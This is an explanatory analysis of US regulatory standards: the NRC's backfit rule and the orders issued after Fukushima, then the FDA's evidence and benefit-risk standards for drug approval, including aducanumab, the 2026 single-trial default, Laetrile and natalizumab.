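The compliance exception is broader than it may seem. In 2004 the NRC sent a letter to owners of pressurized-water reactors about debris that could block the recirculation of emergency cooling water after an accident. Staff had analyzed four scenarios, and in some of them the costs exceeded the benefits, according to the NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*. But they classified the matter as compliance, so the owners could not avoid it by citing the cost.

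According to Allison and colleagues, an owner can contest the staff's answers by claiming that a supposedly routine request is really a backfit, disputing the use of an exception, or asking the NRC to modify or withdraw a change that staff consider worth its cost. The 1986 procedures gave owners an appeal at every stage and did not provide for public comment, which was one of the UCS's grievances.

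### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, NRC staff propose an extra backup pump at a plant with 20 years left on its license. The pump would reduce the frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 a year. If such an accident happened, the people around the plant would receive a total dose of 1 million person-rem, equivalent to a million people each receiving one rem, a unit of radiation dose.

The expected dose that the pump averts is:

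1/100,000 a year × 1,000,000 person-rem × 20 years = 200 person-rem

To compare this with the cost, the NRC needs a dollar value for a person-rem, which it derives from the value it places on a statistical life and the estimated chance that a rem of radiation causes a fatal cancer. In 2022 it raised the figure from $2,000 to $5,200, before any later adjustment for inflation. At $5,200, the pump's benefit is about $1.04 million (200 × $5,200). The pump fails the cost test on these numbers if buying, installing and maintaining it costs more than that, including any revenue lost while the plant is shut down for the work.

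Several assumptions can change the result:

- Discounting. The benefit arrives at $52,000 a year, and NRC analyses discount future amounts at both 3 and 7 percent. The benefit is then worth about $770,000 at 3 percent and $550,000 at 7 percent. A $600,000 pump would pass at the lower rate and fail at the higher one.
- Property. If the accident would also cause $10 billion of damage outside the plant, the pump averts an expected $2 million of it ($10 billion × 1/100,000 × 20), about twice the value of the averted radiation. One of the UCS's complaints in 1985 was that the prescribed analysis ignored the savings from preventing an accident. The 1987 court did not reach that point.
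- Small doses. Much of the million person-rem may consist of very small doses to a great many people. Adding them up makes sense only under the linear no-threshold model, in which even tiny doses carry some risk. If the NRC stopped counting the smallest doses, fewer backfits would pass.
- Remaining life. With five years left on the license instead of 20, the pump would avert only 50 person-rem, worth $260,000 before discounting.

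The pump must also provide a "substantial" increase in protection, however cheap it is. Its effect equals a tenth of the NRC's core-damage benchmark. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", so staff would have to argue that this effect is large enough.

If the NRC found that the plant needed the pump for adequate protection, it would have to order the pump regardless of this arithmetic, even at a cost of $100 million.

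### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC issued three orders to American plants, and a fourth in 2013. The NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors* contains the legal grounds for the orders.

| Order | What it required | Legal basis |
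|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Strategies for coping with external events worse than the plant's design assumed | Adequate protection |
| March 2012 | Reliable hardened vents for the containment | Adequate protection |
| March 2012 | Reliable instruments for spent fuel pools | Administrative exemption from the backfit rule |
| June 2013 | Hardened vents that still work during a severe accident | Adequate protection for venting that prevents or limits core damage; cost-justified improvement for the ability to work in a severe accident |

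The NRC prepared no cost-benefit analysis for the first two orders, because such an analysis is irrelevant once the agency finds a measure necessary for adequate protection. The plants had held valid licenses for years and had not changed, but the NRC had learned more about what could happen to them. The two-tier structure worked quickly here, and as the 1987 court intended.

The order on fuel pools is harder to fit into the rule. The NRC regarded the instruments as a significant safety improvement, but it neither found them necessary for adequate protection nor showed that they were worth their cost. The commissioners exempted the order from their own rule, calling it a "highly exceptional action" tied to the extraordinary circumstances of Fukushima. Section 50.109 lists no such exception. The NRC had also used an administrative exemption for part of a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts. If the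 NRC can exempt actions it considers important enough, the rule constrains it less than the text suggests.

The 2013 order on vents for boiling-water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments tested the cost-justification standard. Operators open a vent to release steam and gas before the pressure can break the containment. NRC staff estimated a net loss of $50 million to $77 million for the Mark I plants and $45 million to $100 million for the Mark II plants. The NRC nevertheless classified the requirement as a cost-justified substantial improvement. It relied on considerations that staff had not given a dollar value, including the control of hydrogen and "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection in case one fails.

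The NRC also treated parts of a 2009 rule on plant security as cost-justified, although the rule had a calculated net cost of between $590 million and $857 million. The calculation showed a net cost because staff lacked the information and models to put a value on the rule's benefits. The NRC's approach is partly reasonable, since nobody can calculate how often terrorists will attack the way they can calculate how often a pump will fail. But it means that a change can fail the calculation in the worked example and still become mandatory.

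But the NRC did not require filters on the vents. A vent that protects the containment during a meltdown also releases radioactive material, and a filter would catch much of it. In 2012 the staff recommended filters, again relying partly on defense in depth. The commissioners ordered the severe-accident vents without filters and told the staff to study filtering in a separate rulemaking. The commissioners ended that rulemaking in 2015. By then the staff had calculated that the risk of fatal cancer to people near these plants was already far below the NRC's 1986 safety goal, so filters could not provide a substantial increase in protection.

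The two decisions are hard to reconcile by calculation alone. The commissioners accepted defense in depth as a reason to require stronger vents despite a calculated loss, but not as a reason to require filters. A filter's main benefit may also have fallen outside the safety goal. The goal concerns the risk to an individual's health, but the worst damage at Fukushima was contaminated land and the displacement of the people who lived there.

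### Does the rule freeze old designs?

Critics can point out that the rule protects whatever the NRC accepted when it licensed the plant and puts the burden of proof on staff who want something better. The calculation also favors leaving the oldest plants unchanged, because they have the fewest years left in which to benefit and are often the most expensive to alter. As the pump example shows, the same device can be worth four times as much at a plant with 20 years left as at one with five.

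Owners might not make worthwhile improvements without an order. Judge Williams, who supported cost-benefit analysis, explained in a footnote that bankruptcy and legal limits on liability mean an owner would not pay the full cost of an accident, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

The NRC defends the rule as producing "order, discipline, and predictability", in the words of Allison and colleagues. Owners can plan and borrow money against a known set of requirements. Staff must explain what a change is for before they impose it, and cannot simply ask for whatever the newest plants have. Limiting changes can also improve safety, because each change takes up operators' attention and can introduce faults. The rule therefore requires staff to consider the complexity a change would add.

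The rule constrains formal orders better than informal pressure, because an owner who installs something to please an inspector pays for a backfit that never went through the analysis. In 1989 and 1990, owners surveyed by the NRC complained that its staff treated optional measures as mandatory. Some feared that the agency would regard them as unresponsive if they declined such measures or filed an appeal.

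On balance, the objection holds for second-tier improvements but not for first-tier ones. The 2012 orders show that the rule does not stop the NRC from acting when it believes that protection has become inadequate. But the NRC has to be willing to make that finding, and it has reason to hesitate, since declaring a measure necessary for adequate protection means admitting that plants it licensed are not safe enough to run without it. The exception for "redefining" adequate protection makes this easier, because the NRC can attribute the change to new knowledge. The most prominent recent examples came only after three reactors melted down in Japan.

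### Proposals in 2026

The NRC last amended section 50.109 in July 2024, according to the text in force in mid-July 2026. Two proposals from 2026 concern backfits, and one of them would probably amend the section.

The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, responds to Executive Order 14300's instruction to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The relevant part covers plants licensed under Part 52 or Part 53 that use a design or manufacturing license the agency has already approved. Such designs have their own restrictions on NRC-ordered changes, separate from section 50.109. The proposal would remove "increased standardization" as a ground for the commissioners to modify a certified design, as Patel reported. This change is modest because they could still act on a safety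 problem.

The second proposal, from September, would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, according to gHale. Section 50.109 governs this process, although the agency's list of the main changes does not name the section. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline listed the final version for the end of March 2027. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described the rule on earlier government authorizations as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

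The existing rule already makes the NRC's other reforms harder to reverse, because it generally does not apply when the agency relaxes a requirement but does apply when the agency restores one at a licensed plant. Suppose the NRC drops its "as low as reasonably achievable" duty in 2027 and licenses a plant with thinner shielding in 2029. If a later commission required thicker shielding there, that would be a backfit. The commission would have to show a substantial increase in protection that justified the cost of rebuilding, or find that the licensed shielding no longer gave adequate protection.

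## Substantial evidence that a drug works, and the move to one trial

Congress wrote a test of the evidence for drugs into section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which it did not do for reactors. A company whose evidence fails that test cannot sell its drug, even if the drug is harmless. Congress created the test in 1962 and has made one major change to it, in 1997. The FDA's view of how many trials a company needs has changed more, most recently in 2026.

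### The 1962 test

Before 1962 the FDA reviewed new drugs only for safety, and an application took effect automatically unless the agency blocked it. Between 1938 and 1962, 9,457 applications took effect, according to the Supreme Court opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973, on FindLaw). Under the 1962 amendments, a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, and the agency had to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, as drug law defines that term.

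Section 505(d) defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including tests in people, by experts "qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the results that the drug will do what its label claims when patients use it as the label directs.

Prescribing a drug every day therefore does not by itself make a doctor an expert. Even qualified experts cannot make up for a weak study by endorsing it. In *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Heckler*, a dispute over a group of enzyme drugs, the manufacturers called experts who had reviewed the studies and testified that the drugs worked. The FDA's administrative law judge reviewed each study and found none of them adequate and well controlled, according to the opinion on Justia. Without such a study, the experts had no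 legally acceptable basis for their conclusion.

The test is less strict about contrary evidence. The Supreme Court noted in *Hynson* that Congress chose "substantial evidence" instead of "preponderance" of the evidence. Under a preponderance test, a company would have to show that its drug more likely works than not, taking all the evidence together. Section 505(d) requires only that qualified experts could responsibly conclude from good studies that the drug works, and it has no rule for what the FDA should do when one good study succeeds and another fails.

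### What makes a trial adequate and well controlled

Suppose 200 people with back pain take a new drug, and 120 of them feel better a month later. This is weak evidence that the drug works, because back pain often goes away without treatment and people who expect to improve tend to report that they have. An FDA regulation, section 314.126 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the features a trial needs to rule out such explanations.

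The most important feature is a control group. If 120 of 200 people improve on a drug, and 100 of 200 similar people improve on a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the drug, the best estimate is that the drug helped 20 people. The regulation recognizes five kinds of control: a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, no treatment, a treatment already known to work, and the recorded history of earlier patients, called a historical control. Each has limits. For example, if a new drug performs about as well as an older one, both may have worked in that trial or neither may have. The FDA usually reserves historical controls for special cases, such as a disease that predictably kills or a drug whose effect is obvious, like a general anesthetic.

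Investigators must also assign patients so that the groups are comparable, ordinarily at random. If doctors could choose, they might give the drug to their healthier patients. Blinding keeps patients, investigators or both from knowing who received the drug, so that their hopes do not influence the results. It can fail even in a well-designed trial, for example when a side effect reveals who is taking the drug.

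The last safeguard is a plan for analyzing the results, which the company writes into the trial's protocol. Without a plan, the company could measure pain, sleep, mobility and seven other outcomes, then report whichever looked best. If each outcome had a 2.5 percent chance of favoring a useless drug, and the ten were independent, the chance that at least one would favor it is about 22 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The regulation is surprisingly lenient, because a company whose protocol has no analysis plan should simply explain in its report how it selected its methods. The agency's current advice is stricter and calls for a primary analysis that the company specifies in advance.

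The regulation also allows the FDA to waive any of these criteria for a particular trial. It does not set a minimum number of patients, a required level of statistical confidence or a required number of trials.

### Testimonials and the *Hynson* case

The 1962 test also applied to drugs already on the market, about 4,000 of which the FDA had cleared for safety alone. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and its expert panels examined about 16,500 claims. They found that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness and that only 434 drugs worked for everything their makers claimed.

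One of the others was Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. When the company first applied, the FDA told it that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims, but the agency could not then refuse a drug on that ground. For the Academy's review, the company submitted a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not persuaded, and neither was the FDA when the company sent more material. The agency withdrew its approval without holding the hearing the company had requested.

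In 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's approach, including regulations that excluded isolated case reports and "random experience" as evidence. The Court found that Congress had concluded in 1962 that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". A company with no better evidence had no right to a hearing. The Court reasoned that the FDA had thousands of drugs to review and could never finish if it had to hold a hearing for each one, including those with no chance of success.

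The approval requirement covers only "new" drugs, and a drug can stop being new once experts generally recognize it as safe and effective. Hynson argued that doctors' testimony and the published literature could establish this recognition. The Court also held that general recognition requires at least as much evidence as approval does. Otherwise, a drug that failed the approval test could stay on the market because doctors believed in it, even though Congress wrote the test because doctors' beliefs are unreliable.

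The ruling let the FDA refuse a hearing if a study plainly lacked a required feature, such as an analysis of its results. But some criteria call for judgment, such as whether the method of choosing patients gave "adequate assurance" that they were suitable. The Court warned that the agency might not be able to reject a study on those grounds without hearing the company out. Hynson itself benefited from this caution, because a majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to earn a hearing.

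### Why two trials became the norm

Section 505(d) refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA generally read this to mean at least two. The scientific reason for requiring a second is that a single trial can succeed by luck.

Under the usual convention, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of favoring the drug, or 1 in 40. Statisticians call this a one-sided significance level of 0.025, and FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, describes it as common. If a company must succeed in two independent trials, a useless drug has to be lucky twice:

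0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

The FDA needs to know how likely a drug is to work once its trials have succeeded. That depends on what share of the drugs companies test actually work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has 90 percent power, meaning it detects a working drug nine times out of ten.

- If each drug gets one trial, 90 working drugs succeed, along with about 22.5 of the 900 useless ones. A drug that succeeds works 80 percent of the time (90 ÷ 112.5).
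- If each drug needs two successes, 81 working drugs pass (100 × 0.9 × 0.9), along with 0.56 of a useless one (900 ÷ 1,600). A drug that passes works 99 percent of the time (81 ÷ 81.56).

Requiring a second trial also has a downside for patients, because the FDA then rejects 19 of the 100 working drugs, compared with 10 after a single trial.

The benefit of a second trial shrinks as the drugs entering trials get better:

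| Share of tested drugs that work | Chance that a drug works after one success | Chance after two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 42% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 3 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |

A company could get the same protection against luck from one larger trial. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the square of the sum of two values, one set by the error rate and the other by the power. At the usual error rate and 90 percent power, the square is (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 10.5. At an error rate of 1 in 1,600 and the same power, it is (3.23 + 1.28)², or about 20.3. So one trial nearly twice the normal size would be as hard for a useless drug to pass as two ordinary trials, and it would miss fewer drugs that work.

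A trial can mislead because of bias as well as luck, and enrolling more people does not remove bias. Investigators may guess who is taking the drug, for example, or patients may drop out because of its side effects. Two identical trials can share the same flaw, so the FDA considers two trials of different designs potentially more persuasive than an exact repetition. A company testing a diabetes drug might run one trial in patients who rely on diet and exercise, and another in patients who already take two or three medicines.

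### The 1997 amendment

In 1997 Congress added a second way to meet the standard. The FDA may treat one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence if it determines, "based on relevant science", that together they are enough to establish effectiveness. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, but the company can obtain it before or after the trial. Because Congress wrote "may", a company with one good trial cannot insist on approval.

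The law firm newsletter *One and Done*, from Gibson Dunn, points out that the two-trial requirement has therefore been a practice, not a statutory mandate, since 1997. The practice had many exceptions. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing and colleagues, 2014) examined drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2012. The median approved use had two pivotal trials, which are the trials meant to prove that a drug works, but about 37 percent of approved uses had only one.

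One-trial approvals later became more common. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. These counts use different methods, so they do not form a single trend line, but by 2020 the FDA no longer usually followed the two-trial rule.

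### Aducanumab

The FDA's most disputed recent decision about effectiveness involved aducanumab, a drug that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease and tested in two large trials. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and about 1,640 patients each. Biogen stopped both early in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

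Later that year, after analyzing more data, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full high dose for long enough. This could be right, but the company arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, which an analysis plan is supposed to prevent.

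A single successful trial is weaker evidence if the company can run two and rely on whichever succeeds. For a useless drug, the chance of at least one false success in two trials is about 4.9 percent (1 − 0.975²), nearly twice the risk with one trial and about 80 times the risk when both must succeed.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight said no, one said yes and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked the committee whether it could reasonably treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

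The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on a basis it had not put to the committee, and three of the advisers resigned. The FDA used accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases that allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, used to predict how patients will feel, function or survive instead of measuring that directly. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. Aducanumab had clearly reduced amyloid plaque in both trials, and the FDA decided that this reduction met the standard.

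Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, as drug law defines it, so it does not lower the standard of proof. In this case the FDA changed what Biogen had to prove. It approved aducanumab on good evidence that the drug removed plaque, although the evidence that it slowed dementia was conflicting.

The FDA required another trial to confirm a clinical benefit, but Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 before finishing the trial. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in their trials, so amyloid may have been a better surrogate than the critics thought. But nobody has established whether aducanumab itself helped patients, and nobody is likely to now that Biogen has dropped it.

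### The 2026 default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the FDA would by default base approvals of novel products on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) that the default covers treatments for common diseases as well as rare ones.

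The FDA can still ask for a second trial. Prasad and Makary wrote that it might do so if the drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, if the trial measures a surrogate, short-term or fluctuating outcome, or if the trial has some other weakness.

The FDA announced the one-trial policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* rather than in a regulation or guidance document. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The journal article could not change section 505(d), and did not need to, because the 1997 amendment already allowed the FDA to accept one trial.

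### What counts as confirmatory evidence

Four months later the FDA issued the draft guidance, which revises a 2019 draft. The 2019 draft discussed two trials first and one trial plus confirmatory evidence second, and the 2026 draft reverses that order.

Under the new draft, a company with one trial should generally have either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. The draft allows more flexibility when a disease is severe or rare, or has no adequate treatment.

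| Confirmatory evidence | Example | When the 2026 draft accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the same drug for a closely related use | A cancer drug that already works in patients whom other treatments failed | Counts as strong evidence |
| Trials of approved drugs in the same class | Several similar drugs with consistent effects on the same outcome | Counts as strong evidence |
| Early-stage results | Data supporting the drug's mechanism and dose | May be enough if the main trial is highly persuasive |
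| Evidence of mechanism | A drug that corrects the single enzyme defect causing a disease | May be enough where flexibility is appropriate |
| Natural history of the disease | A patient registry showing how briefly people survive untreated | May be enough where flexibility is appropriate |

The draft is narrower than the announcement suggested. Prasad and Makary listed mechanistic science, animal models and real-world evidence alongside trial data as possible confirmation. Under the draft, confirmation for an ordinary drug with an ordinary trial is expected to come from other well-controlled trials, though these can be trials of a different drug or for a different disease. A company relying on another company's data may also need the other company's permission or a different type of application.

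The highly persuasive trial is the more novel route. It should typically enroll a broad group of patients at several sites, including enough Americans, and compare the drug with current standard care. It should measure an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm. The results should be strong both clinically and statistically, and should largely agree across secondary outcomes and important subgroups. Few patients should have missing data. If a trial meets these criteria, the FDA expects that the early-stage results that justified starting it may be enough confirmation. Most companies will already have such results, so the requirement for confirmatory evidence may add little on this route.

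The draft sensibly accounts for the probabilities in the table above. It warns that the usual 2.5 percent error rate may be too lenient for a single trial when a drug was unlikely to work, for instance because scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well. If only 1 drug in 50 works, a single trial with 90 percent power would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for 95 percent of positive results to be correct. The draft gives no such figure, so companies will have to negotiate the error rate with FDA staff. It also allows a rate above 2.5 percent in some cases, where rejecting a working drug would do the most harm.

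The draft also addresses the problem that aducanumab raised. The FDA will consider all relevant trials. A well-controlled trial that finds no effect and rules out a meaningful one could cast doubt on a successful trial, unless there is a "clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. People would still have disagreed about whether Biogen's explanation was compelling.

FDA staff may recommend a second trial when the participants in the first do not represent the patients who will use the drug, or when the first does not provide enough data to judge the drug's safety and weigh its harms against its benefits. The company can still propose a better single trial instead.

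None of this was final in early December 2026. The FDA issued the draft on June 24 and took comments until September 22. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, an article by a lawyer and a consultant in Clinical Supply Leader, still described it as a draft on December 3. By then, Makary and Prasad had both left the posts they held when they announced the policy.

### Arguments over the change

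Prasad and Makary gave the same figures, in which a second trial cuts false successes from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that these figures describe inert substances, which companies rarely test any more. Researchers now understand many diseases well enough to design a drug for a particular target and to check that it reaches the target before the pivotal trial begins. Prasad and Makary believe that modern drugs belong in the lower rows of the table, where a second trial adds little.

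Their example was imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and after doctors adopted it, the death rate from the disease fell sharply enough to show up in national cancer statistics.

Prasad and Makary are right about drugs like imatinib, but a default applies to drugs in general, and imatinib is unusually successful. Aducanumab also had a specific target and was shown to reach it in both trials, yet the trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited. A plausible mechanism is therefore much stronger evidence of benefit in some diseases than in others. Prasad and Makary recognize this by making exceptions for vague mechanisms and surrogate outcomes, so the policy's effect depends on how often the FDA uses those exceptions. The investment bank RBC called this "a key unknown," according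 to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

Supporters also point to cost and time. Prasad and Makary cited estimates that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and noted that such trials can take years. With one trial, patients would get working drugs sooner, and the FDA would reject fewer of them by chance. Prasad and Makary wrote that lower costs might remove an argument companies use to justify high prices, but they did not predict that prices would fall.

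They also argued that two trials can provide false assurance, because a second trial does not help if it repeats a mistake in the first, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment or choosing the analysis after seeing the data. They added that FDA staff could examine a trial's design more closely if they had only one to review. This is a good argument for better trials, but it does not show that one good trial is as informative as two.

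Critics worry mainly about weaker evidence. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the policy appeared to undermine the FDA's commitment to patients. Kaplan found that the number of studies behind approvals fell while the share sponsored by companies grew, and wrote that this raised concerns about the evidence for both safety and effectiveness. When the FDA relies on one trial, usually run by the company that will profit from the drug, it loses the independent check that a second trial would provide on unnoticed mistakes.

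Relying on a single trial is also risky for the company. The Clinical Supply Leader article gives a hypothetical 4 percent chance that a supply failure, such as spoiled doses, would ruin a given trial's data. The chance of losing two independent trials would then be 0.16 percent, so a company that ran only one would be 25 times as likely to end up with no usable trial.

Other observers doubted that much would change. *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), published by the trade publication BioCentury, suggested that the FDA's leaders were presenting an existing practice as new. It predicted that the surge in drug development that Prasad and Makary expected was unlikely to arrive. RBC called the policy "more evolution than revolution". Prasad and Makary had already argued that defaults shape how institutions behave, even when exceptions are common. They have a point, because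 companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, and now FDA staff have to explain why it isn't.

The change may matter less for companies that also sell in Europe, because they may decide to run a second trial anyway to get approval there. Since 2001 the European Medicines Agency has accepted applications with a single pivotal study, but it requires "exceptionally compelling" results and statistical evidence considerably stronger than the usual threshold. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader.

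## Weighing a drug's benefits against its risks

A company must show that its drug is safe as well as effective, but Congress never defined "safe". Under the U.S. Code, the FDA has three safety grounds for refusing an application: the company did not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", the results do not show that the drug is safe, or the agency lacks the information to decide. None of these grounds sets a limit on deaths or injuries. The approval regulations do not define "safe" either, as the FDA acknowledged in *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013).

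The FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on its label. If it required drugs to be harmless, it could approve almost none, because any drug can have adverse effects. Under this standard, a drug that kills 1 patient in 1,000 could be safe for lung cancer but not for hay fever. Even before the 1962 effectiveness requirement, the FDA considered whether a drug worked when it judged the safety of toxic drugs and of treatments for life-threatening diseases.

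### Laetrile and patients who are dying

The Supreme Court endorsed the FDA's reading in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). The case concerned Laetrile, a name for several substances related to amygdalin, a compound in fruit kernels. Promoters sold Laetrile as a cancer treatment, and in 1975 terminally ill patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from interfering with its sale. The FDA held hearings and found no adequate and well-controlled studies showing that Laetrile was safe or effective.

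The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with the patients anyway and allowed them to receive Laetrile injections under a doctor's supervision. It reasoned that they would die of cancer regardless of treatment, so the words "safety" and "effectiveness" had "no reasonable application" to them.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Marshall wrote that the Act covers "any new drug" and has exceptions for experimental drugs and some older ones, but none for drugs given to the dying. He also found that members of Congress in the 1930s had worried about fraudulent cures for fatal illnesses, including cancer.

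Marshall wrote that a drug is effective for a dying patient if it does what its maker claims, which may be to prolong life or reduce pain, even if it cures no one. It is unsafe, for a dying patient as for anyone else, if the possibility of benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. The appeals court had implicitly accepted that a drug can be unsafe for the dying when it limited patients to injections of Laetrile, presumably because the FDA had found some evidence that it was toxic when swallowed.

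A patient can die from taking a harmless drug instead of a treatment that works. Doctors often cannot tell who is beyond help, and one cancer specialist told the FDA that a patient "can be said to be terminal only after he dies". An exemption for the dying would therefore have included some patients whom ordinary treatment could have saved. It would also have covered every other drug offered to such patients, however toxic, and Marshall listed earlier cancer "cures", including a paste of glycerin and limburger cheese.

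His argument is weaker for patients who have already tried every accepted treatment. He pointed out that they could still join clinical trials, and that more than 90,000 cancer patients had taken part in government research programs in 1977. He left any further exception to Congress. The Court did not decide whether patients had a constitutional right to the drug. In 2018, Congress created an exception with the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening diseases obtain drugs that have passed only the first stage of human testing.

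### The framework Congress required in 2012

After *Rutherford*, the FDA still had no standard way to explain how it weighed benefits against risks. It published its reviews, but outsiders found the reasoning hard to follow. In 2009 the agency began studying its difficult decisions and interviewing the staff who had made them, so that it could design a common format. In 2012 Congress required a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework", but specified that this did not alter the criteria for approval. The framework therefore governs how the FDA organizes and explains its decisions without changing how safe a drug must be.

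The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) contains the current version. Reviewers consider four subjects:

- the condition, including how severe it is and whom it affects
- current treatments, including how well they work and which patients they fail
- the new drug's benefit, including its size, its duration and whether it matters to patients
- the drug's risks, and what the company or the FDA can do to manage them

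For each subject, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion without adding up scores. The FDA calls the outcome a "qualitative, subjective judgment".

The first two subjects largely determine how much risk the FDA will tolerate. It accepts more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients lack good treatments. It accepts less when safer alternatives exist or when healthy people will take the drug to prevent an illness.

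Under the fourth subject, a company may be able to make a dangerous drug's benefits outweigh its risks by lowering the dose, limiting the drug to patients likely to benefit, or monitoring them for early signs of harm. In 2007, Congress enacted *§ 355–1* of the U.S. Code, which allows the FDA to require a formal program of restrictions if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks.

### Natalizumab

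In multiple sclerosis (MS), immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibers, which causes relapses and often lasting disability. Natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, is an antibody that stops immune cells in the blood from entering the brain. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on one year of results from two trials.

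Natalizumab reduced the relapse rate by 68 percent compared with placebo in the first year of one of those trials, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies in Multiple Sclerosis*. *Number needed to treat and Number needed to harm*, from the European research project IMI PROTECT, gives the benefit as numbers of patients. Of every 1,000 patients on natalizumab, 280 had a relapse, compared with 540 on placebo, and 110 became more disabled, compared with 230 on placebo.

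Within weeks of the approval, Biogen reported the first cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. A common virus causes it, mostly in people with weakened immune systems. The drug creates this danger the same way it treats MS, by keeping immune cells out of the brain, where they would fight the infection. Two of the patients had MS and had taken natalizumab for more than two years along with another immune drug, interferon beta-1a, and one of them died. A third patient, who had Crohn's disease, died after eight doses.

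Biogen stopped selling natalizumab in February 2005, and the FDA halted the trials. About 7,000 patients had started the drug since its approval, according to *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML*.

Jones and Katz reported in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* that the FDA had seen no cases of PML before it approved natalizumab, when about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for at least a year. That record was weak evidence of safety, because if a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 33 percent chance (0.999¹¹⁰⁰) that a group of 1,100 patients will include no case.

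To estimate the rate of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), researchers evaluated 3,116 people who had recently taken natalizumab in trials. *Evaluation of patients treated with natalizumab for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2006) reports that an expert panel examined 44 suspicious cases, ruled out PML in 43 and could not settle one because test results were missing. The three already known cases were the only confirmed ones, which gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 monthly doses. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, and nobody knew the risk of longer treatment.

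In March 2006 the FDA's advisory committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back. The agency agreed on June 5, while acknowledging that more patients would die from it (FDAnews, 2006).

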